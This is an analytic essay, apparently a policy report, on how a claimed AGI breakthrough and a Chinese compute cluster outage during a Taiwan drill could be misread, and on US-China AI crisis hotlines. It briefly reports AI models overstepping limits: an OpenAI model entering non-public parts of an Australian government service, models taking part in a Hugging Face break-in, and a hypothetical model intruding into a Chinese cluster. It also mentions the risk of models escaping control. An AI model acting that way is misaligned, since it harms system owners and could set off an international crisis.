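Experts also disagree about whether China is racing for AGI. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that several of them insisted for a long time that China was not "AGI-pilled". In a quiet month, Washington can accept a mix of readings, but on day 3 an official briefing the president would be tempted to pick one. If China is racing for AGI, the cluster was a strategic weapons project and its failure is a huge event, but if China mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals, the failure is an expensive problem for a company.

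CNAS also divides the competition into phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. It warns that the phases could blur if nobody can see AGI arrive. The two governments might then disagree about which phase they were in. After the company's announcement on day 2, Beijing might conclude that the United States had AGI, while American officials who doubted the claim thought both countries were still pursuing it. Washington would see no reason for China to be alarmed, so it might interpret Chinese precautions as preparation for an attack.

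The motive for force also depends on the phase, because a country has most reason to sabotage a rival that is about to succeed. Once the rival has a working model and copies of it, destroying one data center accomplishes much less. CNAS recommends that Washington prepare to copy or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. A rumor that AGI was a month away could therefore be more dangerous than an announcement that it had arrived.

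### How Chinese media read CNAS

CNAS recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might try to stop China from developing AGI. Stokes wanted officials to consider options such as spying, cyberattacks and military strikes on Chinese data centers, including preventive strikes. He said at an online event on September 3 that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence such actions would require.

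A day later the Chinese news site Guancha ran a headline saying that an American think tank had proposed attacking Chinese data centers. The article itself was more careful. It described a public discussion of strikes, quoted an American critic who called the idea reckless, and conceded that a think tank's paper is not a government decision, but said such talk still poisons the atmosphere. On September 5, Kankan News, a Shanghai outlet, treated the paper as proof of America's "black hand".

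The paper did discuss strikes, but it proposed only studying them as an option. Within about a week, with no crisis under way, the two outlets had turned this into a proposal to carry them out. A Chinese official who remembered only the headline would probably think of it when a computing cluster stopped working. American officials might not remember the paper at all, since Washington think tanks publish similar papers every week.

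### Defensive moves that look offensive

In a security dilemma, one country's defensive measures frighten another, which then arms itself and frightens the first. To study the thinking behind this, Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments on members of the public in China and the United States for *Perspective-Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024). As the theory predicts, people in both countries did not readily see how threatening their own side's actions looked to the other side.

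The three also tested a popular remedy, asking people to take the other side's perspective. It helped less than scholars had assumed, and it could backfire when people felt a threat to their country's identity or goals. Someone who already considers a rival aggressive may simply imagine aggressive thoughts when taking its perspective. The remedy would probably work poorly for Taiwan, since Beijing regards the island as part of China and many Americans think they should defend its democracy.

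The respondents were ordinary citizens, not presidents or generals. Kertzer's earlier comparison of experiments on political elites and the public found that the two groups usually respond in similar ways, so the result deserves some weight. But the survey measured attitudes to a hypothetical scenario, whereas a leader in a real crisis would have intelligence reports and advisers, and would have to live with the consequences.

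### Two different reasons to attack

A frightened government could attack for either of two reasons, and an AI event and a military drill tend to encourage different ones.

| | Preventive war | Pre-emptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| What leaders fear | The rival will be much stronger later | The rival is about to attack |
| How soon | Months or years | Hours or days |
| What might prompt it in the invented case | The AGI claim | The drill, or the stopped cluster if it looks like an opening blow |
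| What would calm it | Evidence that the lead is small or temporary | Evidence that the rival's forces are not preparing to strike |

A government facing both fears at once could confuse them. Its officials might argue that AI makes war inevitable and, having accepted that, treat weak signs of an attack as enough reason to use force.

For preventive war, a simple calculation shows how the beliefs fit together. Let L be what a government expects to lose if its rival gains a decisive AI lead, as a share of everything it has at stake. Let q be the probability that the lead would really have that effect, r the chance that an attack would prevent it, and C the expected cost of attacking, on the same scale as L. An attack looks worthwhile only if:

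q × r × L > C

For illustration, a leader convinced by talk of superintelligence might set q at 0.9, r at 0.5 and L at 0.8, which makes the left side 0.36. A sceptic might choose 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, which makes it 0.03. Suppose a nuclear war would do three times as much harm as losing everything at stake, because it would also destroy much that a rival could not take. If bombing a data center carried a 10 percent chance of nuclear war, C would be at least 0.3. The sceptic would not attack, but the first leader still might, because 0.3 is less than 0.36.

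Suppose that secret sabotage carries only a 1 percent chance of the same disaster, so that C falls to 0.03. The sceptic would be close to indifferent about sabotage, and the believer would clearly favour it. Leaders who would never start a war over AI might therefore approve sabotage, and the danger would come from how the victim responded. The calculation also assumes that a government must act now or never. If it can wait a month and still act, it should usually wait, because it may learn that q is low.

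### Would leaders believe that an AI lead is decisive?

Some influential Americans think a lead in AI could be decisive. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that a lead in superintelligence will give a country a decisive military advantage, which a lead in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles does not. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how three ideas spread among American policymakers after ChatGPT's release: that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to get it would dominate for good.

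The most worrying version concerns nuclear weapons. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. A country well ahead in AI might then be able to afford enough weapons to destroy its opponent's missiles before they could be launched. Others worry that AI could find submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defense that stops every missile.

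According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that the defender can take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) accepts that AGI would bring military advantages but thinks they are uncertain and easy to exaggerate, and that being first is worth less than people expect.

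The other main reply is that AGI would be slow to produce wealth or power. Its owner would first have to apply it to particular tasks at a reasonable cost, which CNAS thinks might sometimes prove unworkable. Cyberattacks are the obvious exception, so during a short crisis a rival would have more reason to fear a new model's hacking than its weapon designs.

Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers with no experience of it are likely to do so, which would make preventive war less likely. This autumn's mathematical proofs make that prediction harder to believe, but a president can accept that AI proves theorems without accepting that it will disarm China, and there is little sign that either Trump or Xi believes it will. Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins is a slogan, and he has made it while doing business with Beijing.

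Leaders who dismiss superintelligence will also neglect the danger of losing control of it. That danger is the new element in what Rendall and colleagues call the triple risk of an AI race. The other two risks, falling behind a rival and provoking a war, are familiar from earlier arms races. A leader who took loss of control seriously would have a reason to want the American company's model to be under control, whichever country owned it, and perhaps a reason to talk, but might also have one more reason to attack the model.

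### Would they think that time is short?

Arguments about AI in Washington often include a deadline. Anthropic has written that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tightened export controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying their models, but that the opportunity may not last. The company would benefit from these measures, though it may still be right. Officials in Beijing could read the same passage as an American plan to make China's disadvantage permanent by 2028.

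Japan in 1941 is the strongest precedent for a deadline leading to war. After the United States cut off Japan's oil that summer, the country had reserves for perhaps two years, and they shrank while its leaders waited. Those leaders attacked the United States even though they knew its industry was far larger. Chinese leaders might reason similarly if they believed that American chip controls were about to decide the AI contest in America's favor.

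China has less reason to rush into using force over chips than Japan had over oil, because its existing chips keep working and its factories make more each year, whereas Japan's navy was burning through its reserves. The American lead in AI may not be growing either. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at roughly two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months. It also argues that AI has no finish line and that competitors will copy AGI, whatever it turns out to be, just as the Soviet Union ended America's nuclear monopoly after four years.

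A small American lead in AI gives China less reason for preventive war, because China can expect to catch up. It may give the United States more reason, because a country that is losing its lead has less time to use it. The political scientist Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that the largest wars are usually started by dominant powers that fear decline. American officials who think only about Chinese desperation could overlook how Beijing sees the United States' own position.

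Even a real deadline of a year or two would not force leaders to decide in three days. They would feel forced to act that quickly only if they believed the model was already improving itself so fast that next week would be too late. Rendall and colleagues think the risk of war would be greatest if such an "intelligence explosion" were plainly under way. In the invented case, the company has claimed only that it has achieved AGI.

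### Would force help?

Taiwan's factories make most of the advanced chips in American data centers, so China could hurt American AI by cutting off that supply. A blockade would stop shipments to everyone, but if China already couldn't get the best chips, it might lose less than the United States would, at least in AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by the technology analyst Paul Triolo, warns that treating AI as a contest with a single winner makes a US-Chinese conflict more likely, potentially over Taiwan.

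A blockade would be a very slow response to a claimed breakthrough, though. The American company would already have its chips and its model. A chip shortage would take months to delay its next clusters, and it could keep using its current cluster throughout. China would also lose trade worth far more than its AI industry. If Xi attacked Taiwan the week of such a claim, he would probably do it for the island itself, and AI would at most have affected the timing.

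Attacking the AI project directly would be quicker. This is no longer only theoretical, since Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But that happened during a war, and neither host country has nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would work, and find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear power from doing something that looks harmless.

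The United States once faced nearly the same choice about China. John F. Kennedy was so worried about a Chinese atomic bomb that officials studied ways to attack China's nuclear facilities, possibly with Soviet help (William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, 2000). One State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power very much. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, even though China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. China tested a bomb the next month.

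Governments sometimes use force to stop another country's weapons programs. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, largely to remove chemical, biological and nuclear programs that turned out not to exist. That is the clearest modern case of a misreading that led to preventive war. The invasion followed more than a year of argument and preparation, so haste did not cause the mistake. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

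China has nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon put its stockpile at more than 600 warheads in 2024. Nuclear deterrence is the best reason to expect that a misread AI event would not lead to a deliberate attack on either homeland. It protects less against smaller fights. China and the Soviet Union fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and 2025, even though all four had nuclear weapons at the time. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

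### Would they fear that the other side will move first?

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling called this fear the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a man goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

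A small model shows when the fear is enough. Give peace a value of 1 and being attacked first a value of 0. Attacking first is worse than peace but better than being the victim, so its value f lies in between. If p is the probability that the other side is about to attack, waiting is worth 1 − p on average. Leaders who follow this logic attack when f is greater than 1 − p, which is the same as:

p > 1 − f

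If attacking first saves little (f = 0.1), leaders would have to be 90 percent sure that the other side was going to attack before they acted. If it saves a lot (f = 0.6), 40 percent is enough. Suppose that Beijing's threshold is 40 percent and Washington's is 60. Washington thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a Chinese attack, so it waits. Then it learns that Beijing puts the chance of an American attack at 45 percent. That is above Beijing's threshold, so Washington now expects Beijing to strike, and its own estimate rises above 60 percent. Both governments are now ready to attack, even though neither has changed its aims and each would still prefer peace.

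Schelling pointed out that the spiral of mutual fear depends on there being an advantage to striking first. Around Taiwan there is a real advantage, because many American aircraft in the region sit on a few bases within range of Chinese missiles, and a Chinese fleet is easier to hit while it is loading in port than after it has scattered. Cyberattacks can add to the danger because a government may not know that the enemy has already broken into its systems, so both sides could enter a confrontation expecting to win.

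The case for striking first is much weaker for AI projects. Sabotaging a rival's training run leaves its missiles and cyber forces intact, so the attacker's own clusters are no safer. Washington and Beijing could each have a preventive motive to sabotage the other's AI, but neither would gain much safety by going first. A stopped cluster would create pressure for a pre-emptive strike mainly if officials took it as the start of an attack on their armed forces, so the PLA's drill would strongly affect how they interpreted it.

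History also suggests that leaders resist the temptation to attack first. Dan Reiter, in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and judged only three of them pre-emptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on its neighbors in 1967. Even in those, fear of an imminent attack was only part of the motive. Reiter thought the political damage from attacking first usually deterred leaders.

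Three of the 67 wars, about 4.5 percent, were pre-emptive, but that share does not measure how likely a frightened government is to attack. Estimating that likelihood would also require counting every crisis in which leaders feared an attack and waited, and nobody has a complete list. The list would surely be long, which would make pre-emption look even rarer. But very few cases involved two nuclear powers, and none of those involved AI.

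One of Reiter's three wars, China's intervention in Korea, also involved Taiwan. Two days after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, President Harry Truman sent the US Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait to keep the war from spreading. He also told the government on Taiwan to stop attacking the mainland. Zhou Enlai, China's premier, called the move armed aggression against Chinese territory. The historian Chen Jian shows in *China's Road to the Korean War* (1994) that Chinese leaders came to see Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam as fronts in a single American threat. That October, as American troops advanced toward the Chinese border, Mao Zedong sent his army into Korea. It fought the Americans for almost three years, although the United States had nuclear weapons and China had none.

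## Responding and communicating before the facts are known

Beijing mistook Truman's precaution in the Taiwan Strait for aggression, and almost any precaution leaders took in the invented case could be misread the same way. The Chinese cluster stops on day 3, so leaders who want to respond within the first 72 hours would have less than a day to deal with the outage.

### Seven choices

| Choice | What it gains | What the other side would see | How it could confirm a wrong reading |
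|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and investigate | Time for engineers and testers | Silence | An innocent government might be expected to deny everything at once |
| Raise alert levels | Forces that are harder to surprise | Ships and aircraft on the move | The moves look like the next stage of a plan |
| Protect AI sites | Fewer ways in for an attacker | Guards, air defenses, clusters going offline | Only a government expecting retaliation seems to need them |
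| Speak publicly | Calmer allies and markets | An official version of events | An honest early mistake later looks like a lie |
| Ask the other side | Facts that nobody else has | A question that may sound like an accusation | A late or vague answer looks like guilt |
| Share evidence | A claim that the other side can check | Some of what the sender's spies can see | Proof of access to a cluster looks like proof of sabotage |
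| Restrain the company | Fewer exaggerated claims | A company that suddenly goes quiet | Secrecy suggests that the claim was true |

Waiting is usually the safest choice, but leaders need to know what they are waiting for. Finding the cause could take weeks, as it did after Spain's blackout, and nobody can pause a crisis for that long. But leaders could reasonably wait a few hours to learn whether a cooling pump had failed or whether ships in the drill had stopped a freighter.

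A military alert is hard to hide, and an adversary can easily misinterpret it. In October 1973 the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide, including nuclear forces, because it feared that Soviet troops would intervene in the war between Israel and Egypt. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended Politburo meetings, recalled that its members could not understand the alert. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, ended the danger by deciding not to respond, but the Americans could not have counted on that.

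It helps to explain a military movement before the other side notices it. On June 8, 1967, during that year's Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces mistakenly attacked the Liberty, an American spy ship. President Johnson used the new hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying toward the ship only to investigate. The Soviet premier replied that he had passed the message to Egypt.

Protecting AI sites can make a single failure look like a coordinated attack. If Beijing feared more sabotage and disconnected its other large clusters from the internet or shut them down, they would look from abroad as if they had failed too. Officials might reasonably have decided in advance to treat more failures within 48 hours as evidence of a coordinated attack, and the shutdowns would appear to provide it. Beijing could avoid this by announcing the shutdowns, but it would also be telling a suspected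 attacker which clusters were idle.

Governments that speak early tend to stick to what they said. When the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, the Reagan administration quickly accused the Soviets of knowingly destroying a civilian plane. American intelligence analysts soon thought it more likely that the Soviets had mistaken the airliner for a spy plane, but the accusation had already shaped opinion around the world. A president could avoid this on day 3 by saying only what the government knew and when it would say more.

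Sharing evidence with Beijing has failed before. The New York Times reported in February 2022 that American officials had spent three months showing Chinese diplomats intelligence on Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine, hoping China would dissuade Moscow. The Chinese doubted the intelligence and, according to the officials, passed some of it to Russia. Evidence about a Chinese cluster would be even more awkward to share. If American spies learned from a data center's maintenance records that a pump had failed, they could clear the United States of sabotage only by admitting that they had broken into the network.

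Keeping a company quiet can also suggest that it has something to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to tell Stalin. If Washington took over the company's announcements on day 2, Chinese analysts who remembered this would have reason to believe the AGI claim, even if officials had stepped in because they thought it was exaggerated. Asking the company to publish its test results, including the bad ones, would probably do more to calm Beijing, unless the results were alarming.

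### Why Beijing would discount a denial

If Beijing asks whether the United States sabotaged the cluster, Washington will almost certainly say no even if it did. In May 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane, Washington falsely claimed that it had lost a weather aircraft. Nikita Khrushchev then revealed that the Soviets had the pilot.

A costly signal is an act that a government would be unlikely to take if it were lying. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon described two kinds. A leader can sink costs, by paying for something upfront regardless of what happens later, or tie hands, by making a public commitment that would be painful to break. Fearon was mainly interested in threats, and Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) applied the idea to reassurance, in which a state shows that it wants peace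 by making a concession that an aggressor would find too risky.

Let b be what a government gains if the other side believes it, and let c₁ and c₂ be what a given step would cost an innocent and a guilty government. The step distinguishes them if:

c₁ < b < c₂

A denial is weak evidence of innocence because innocent and guilty governments can both issue one with almost no harm to themselves. Opening computer records to outside specialists might be stronger evidence, because an innocent government would expose some secrets, while a guilty one would expose the attack.

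The arithmetic for coincidences also applies here, again with invented numbers. Suppose Beijing puts the chance of American sabotage at 11 percent. If an innocent government would always deny sabotage and a guilty one would deny it 95 percent of the time, a denial lowers the estimate only to 10.5 percent. Now suppose an innocent government would offer to open its records 30 percent of the time and a guilty one 3 percent. Such an offer would lower the estimate to about 1 percent. Without an offer, the estimate would rise only to about 15 percent, because most innocent governments wouldn't make one either. A refusal would therefore be only weak evidence of sabotage.

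During a Taiwan crisis, a signal that reassures Beijing may also frighten Taipei. In August 2022, while the PLA was holding war games over Nancy Pelosi's visit, the White House postponed a routine test of a Minuteman III nuclear missile by 12 days to avoid adding to the tension. It also kept an aircraft carrier in the region longer than planned. Delaying the test was a modest sacrifice, and a senior House Republican attacked it as weakness, which perhaps made the signal more believable in Beijing. There is no good evidence that the delay changed what the PLA did.

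Words alone can still reassure when two people expect to need each other's trust again. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared a US attack. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, phoned his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming. Milley told Congress about the call in 2021. No attack followed, so Li learned that Milley had told him the truth. But the two had known each other for years, and Xi has since removed many of the officers an American general could have built such a relationship with.

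### A timetable for 72 hours

The following timetable is for Washington, and the hours are illustrative. It puts steps that leaders can easily reverse before those that they can't.

| Hours | Event | Decisions | What would justify a stronger response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | The PLA begins an unannounced drill | Look for mobilization and stopped ships. Write down which further events would be alarming | A boarded freighter or signs of mobilization |
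| 12–24 | The drill continues | Ask Beijing when it will end. Explain any American movements in advance | Ships taking up positions to close ports |
| 24–36 | A company claims AGI | Send testers, and ask when the company chose the date. Say that the government has not confirmed the claim | A test showing an ability that someone could use within days |
| 36–48 | First test results arrive | Decide whether to give Beijing a summary | Evidence that someone has stolen the model |
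| 48–54 | The Chinese cluster stops | Ask American agencies and AI companies whether they touched it. Contact Beijing before denying anything in public | Attacks on military networks |
| 54–72 | The cause is still unknown | Offer evidence, set a time for the next message, and cancel precautions that no longer have a purpose | Forces moving in ways that the drill cannot explain |

The question to American companies at hour 48 may be the most important item. OpenAI did not disclose its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in until five days after the victim had announced the break-in. At hour 72, an honest American official might be able to say only that no agency had ordered an attack and that the companies were still checking. That sounds evasive, but a flat denial that proved false would discredit every later message. If Washington promises more news at a stated hour and delivers it, the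 second message will be a little more believable.

Beijing has some easier options. It could publish an end date for the drill, which foreign analysts could check, or say that it does not yet suspect an attack on the cluster. Taipei has less influence over the AI events, but it could confuse matters by publicly suggesting a link before Washington had looked for one.

### From the Beijing summit to the incident channel

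The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Joe Biden. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Diplomats and science officials had shaped the 2024 talks, but this time the work went mainly to the two trade delegations. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai thought this practical because the delegations already met often, and they expected the talks to lean toward trade questions such as export controls. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first such dialogue under Trump.

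Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20 and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Washington had kept chip controls out of the proposal and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the talks, which were part of the trade consultations, candid and constructive.

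Trump and Xi met in Washington that week. On the afternoon of September 25, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, still described the summit as having ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late that night. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs followed on September 26 with *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which listed AI seventh of eight items.

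The two texts are identical on AI except for a few words, as the sentences reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The countries "established" them | The sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
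| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. The term does not appear in the Chinese text or in Xinhua's report of the leaders' next meeting. The difference is trivial in ordinary times, but in a crisis, an official who wanted to avoid sending an alert could argue that a stopped cluster or a runaway hacking program was not a "super intelligence" incident.

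Both texts record only an agreement to establish the channel. Trump had shown little interest in going further. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", while Xi spoke of keeping it under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A line for exchanging warnings is compatible with all three positions, which may be why both governments agreed to it.

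### Did the November round take place?

On November 10 Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he hoped it would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had announced a separate date for the talks.

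Trump and Xi met on November 19. Xinhua's account includes a general call for communication about AI's risks and a plan to draw up an "action plan" for strategic stability, but it does not mention the channel or a round of the dialogue. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Bessent said the next day the leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xinhua's account includes no such rule, and Bessent did not say that the dialogue had met or that the line was working.

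On November 24, Gilad Abiri's commentary in the Chinese outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have announced that it took place. Washington could count the summit conversation as the promised exchange, or even an earlier meeting, since its text said "by November". Specialists may also have met privately, but that would have done little to teach officials who weren't there how to use the line. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

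### What the two governments have not defined

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what kind of notice each side would give. According to Stan, Washington's original proposal covered incidents that amount to national security threats, but on the first day officials are often still trying to establish whether an incident is one.

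A real case shows how hard it would be to set the threshold for sending an alert. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached any individual's records. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Washington would have had to decide whether to send an alert. The harm was slight, but if Chinese investigators had found the intrusion themselves a week later, during a drill near Taiwan, they might have reached a much worse conclusion.

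According to EconoTimes, Bessent said each government would notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. Under that rule, neither side would clearly have to report the stopped cluster. China might regard it as a domestic equipment failure, and the United States would have nothing to report unless it learned that an American model had been involved. Beijing's most urgent question would be whether Americans had caused the outage, but no public text establishes that the line is for inquiries as well as alerts.

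The governments have not said who will staff the line or how fast a reply is due. Cold War agreements offer models for both. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of unexplained nuclear incidents, and of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. In 1987 they agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centers, which had staff on duty around the clock. A similar agreement on AI could cover failures above a certain size, even before anyone knows the cause. EconoTimes cites an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by Christopher LaRoche, who thinks the lack of shared criteria means one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

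Scholars could help with the definitions. Brookings and Tsinghua's security center have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019, which led to a glossary of AI terms for both countries in 2024. Agreeing that a particular outage fits a term is much harder than agreeing on what the term means, but it would be hopeless without a shared definition.

### When nobody answered

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off Hainan island. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on the island without permission. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral who knew many PLA officers, could not get his calls returned. He first met a senior Chinese diplomat roughly 12 hours after the collision. American officials first saw the 24 crew members late on April 3.

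By then both governments had taken public positions. Beijing said the American plane had swerved into the fighter, while Washington said the fighter had flown recklessly. President George W. Bush had also demanded the crew's return. Prueher ended the standoff on April 11 with a letter that said the United States was "very sorry" for Wang's death and for the landing without clearance. Beijing could present the letter as an apology, and Washington could say it had not apologized for the flight. China then released the crew.

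Beijing was probably silent for so long because officials were working out what had happened and who was allowed to speak. An American who took the silence as evidence of a planned attack on the plane would have been wrong. If Beijing were equally slow to answer on day 3 of the invented case, Washington could therefore infer very little from its silence.

On February 4, 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defense ministry later said the American action had not created the right atmosphere. The two countries had shared a defense telephone link since 2008, so a lack of equipment did not prevent the call. Their defense ministers did not hold talks again until April 2024.

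Diplomats did talk during the balloon crisis. The State Department contacted China's embassy about the balloon on February 1, and on February 3 Beijing expressed regret, calling it a civilian airship that the wind had blown off course. Few Americans believed this. In June, the Pentagon still called it a spy balloon but said it had not collected intelligence while crossing the United States. Each government had made claims the other could not accept, and the truth took months to emerge.

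American officials say that Chinese counterparts have compared crisis lines to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. On this view, a reliable hotline makes it safer for the United States to send ships and planes close to China, so Beijing gains by not answering. In September the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) found Beijing's statement light on details. The memorandum would be welcome, but it would not remove Beijing's motive for not answering.

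### Would an AI line do better?

A civilian AI hotline has some advantages. An outage in China would hurt the country, so Beijing would have its own questions and a reason to answer. Answering a call about a software failure would also not imply that Beijing accepts American patrols near the Chinese coast as legitimate.

In the closest precedent, on August 5, 2022, after Pelosi's visit to Taipei, China cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States and suspended civilian cooperation on climate change, drugs, crime and illegal migration. This suggests that in a Taiwan crisis Beijing might close an AI line to show its anger, even if both countries needed it. But the measures did not include economic and trade talks, which is an argument for leaving the line with the trade negotiators.

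One argument against using the Treasury is that, if China blockaded Taiwan, the department would be preparing sanctions on Chinese banks when it might also be asking Beijing to trust its account of a computer failure. Bessent already combined the two roles in a November 20 interview, in which he praised the agreement on human control and also said that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reports. A small technical office with no part in sanctions would be easier to believe, though it might have trouble reaching Xi.

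Suppose an American company discovers on day 3 that one of its models has entered the Chinese cluster, and Washington sends an honest warning. Beijing would get useful information it could check, such as which accounts the model had used. But it might suspect the warning was a cover story for a deliberate attack, as it did when Washington explained the Belgrade bombing. A warning would be more believable if it arrived before China had found the intrusion, because a guilty government would have little reason to reveal an attack nobody had noticed. The warning should also include details that let Chinese engineers stop the damage.

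The two governments could improve the odds by using the line for small incidents in quiet months. Each alert that proved accurate would make the next one easier to believe, and engineers on both sides would learn what a normal reply looked like. Kelly and colleagues call for "a habit of talking" in their full title. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan, cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could begin with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. But the habit would depend on people regularly admitting failures, and a company may not want its government to tell Beijing about an embarrassing one.

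### Plans written in advance

Governments can also make some of these decisions before any alert arrives. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues examined how well the US government could detect and respond to three emergencies: a model escaping human control, foreign theft of a model, and the use of a public model to make biological weapons. They recommended preparing response plans for such cases. A rival's mistaken belief that the United States has attacked it is not among the three and would need its own plan.

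A written plan would matter even more if the US government ran its own AGI project, as the commission that advises Congress on China proposed in 2024. Officials would learn of a breakthrough or a failed run sooner than they do now, because they would not depend on a company to tell them. But they could no longer say that a company had acted on its own. Beijing might just believe that a private company had announced AGI during a drill without asking the White House, but it would not believe that of a state laboratory. It would also treat an intrusion by the laboratory's models as an act of the US government.

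Such a project could plan in advance who may announce a result and whether to delay the announcement if a military crisis has begun. Delay is also risky, because if the result leaked, the delay would look like concealment. The plan could also require engineers to copy the records of a failed run before restarting it, and name an official who can tell another government what went wrong without first clearing every sentence with the intelligence agencies. It should say when each precaution expires, because an extra patrol or a disconnected cluster can easily outlast the fear that led to it.

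Parts of the plan would have to stay secret, especially those on defending the project. Washington could still tell Beijing about the harmless parts in peacetime, for example that it would disconnect its largest clusters after any unexplained failure. Chinese analysts who saw the clusters go offline during a crisis would then already know of an ordinary explanation.

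## What crisis exercises on AI and Taiwan have shown

Officials can test plans like these in advance by playing through an invented crisis. In a tabletop exercise, players take the parts of leaders, hear a briefing and recommend a response, and a facilitator tells them what happens next. In a wargame, somebody also plays the opponent. Several organizations have run exercises on AI emergencies or on Taiwan, and some of the players had held jobs like the ones they played. Most of these exercises cover either an AI event or a confrontation over Taiwan, but not both.

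### Two claims about AGI

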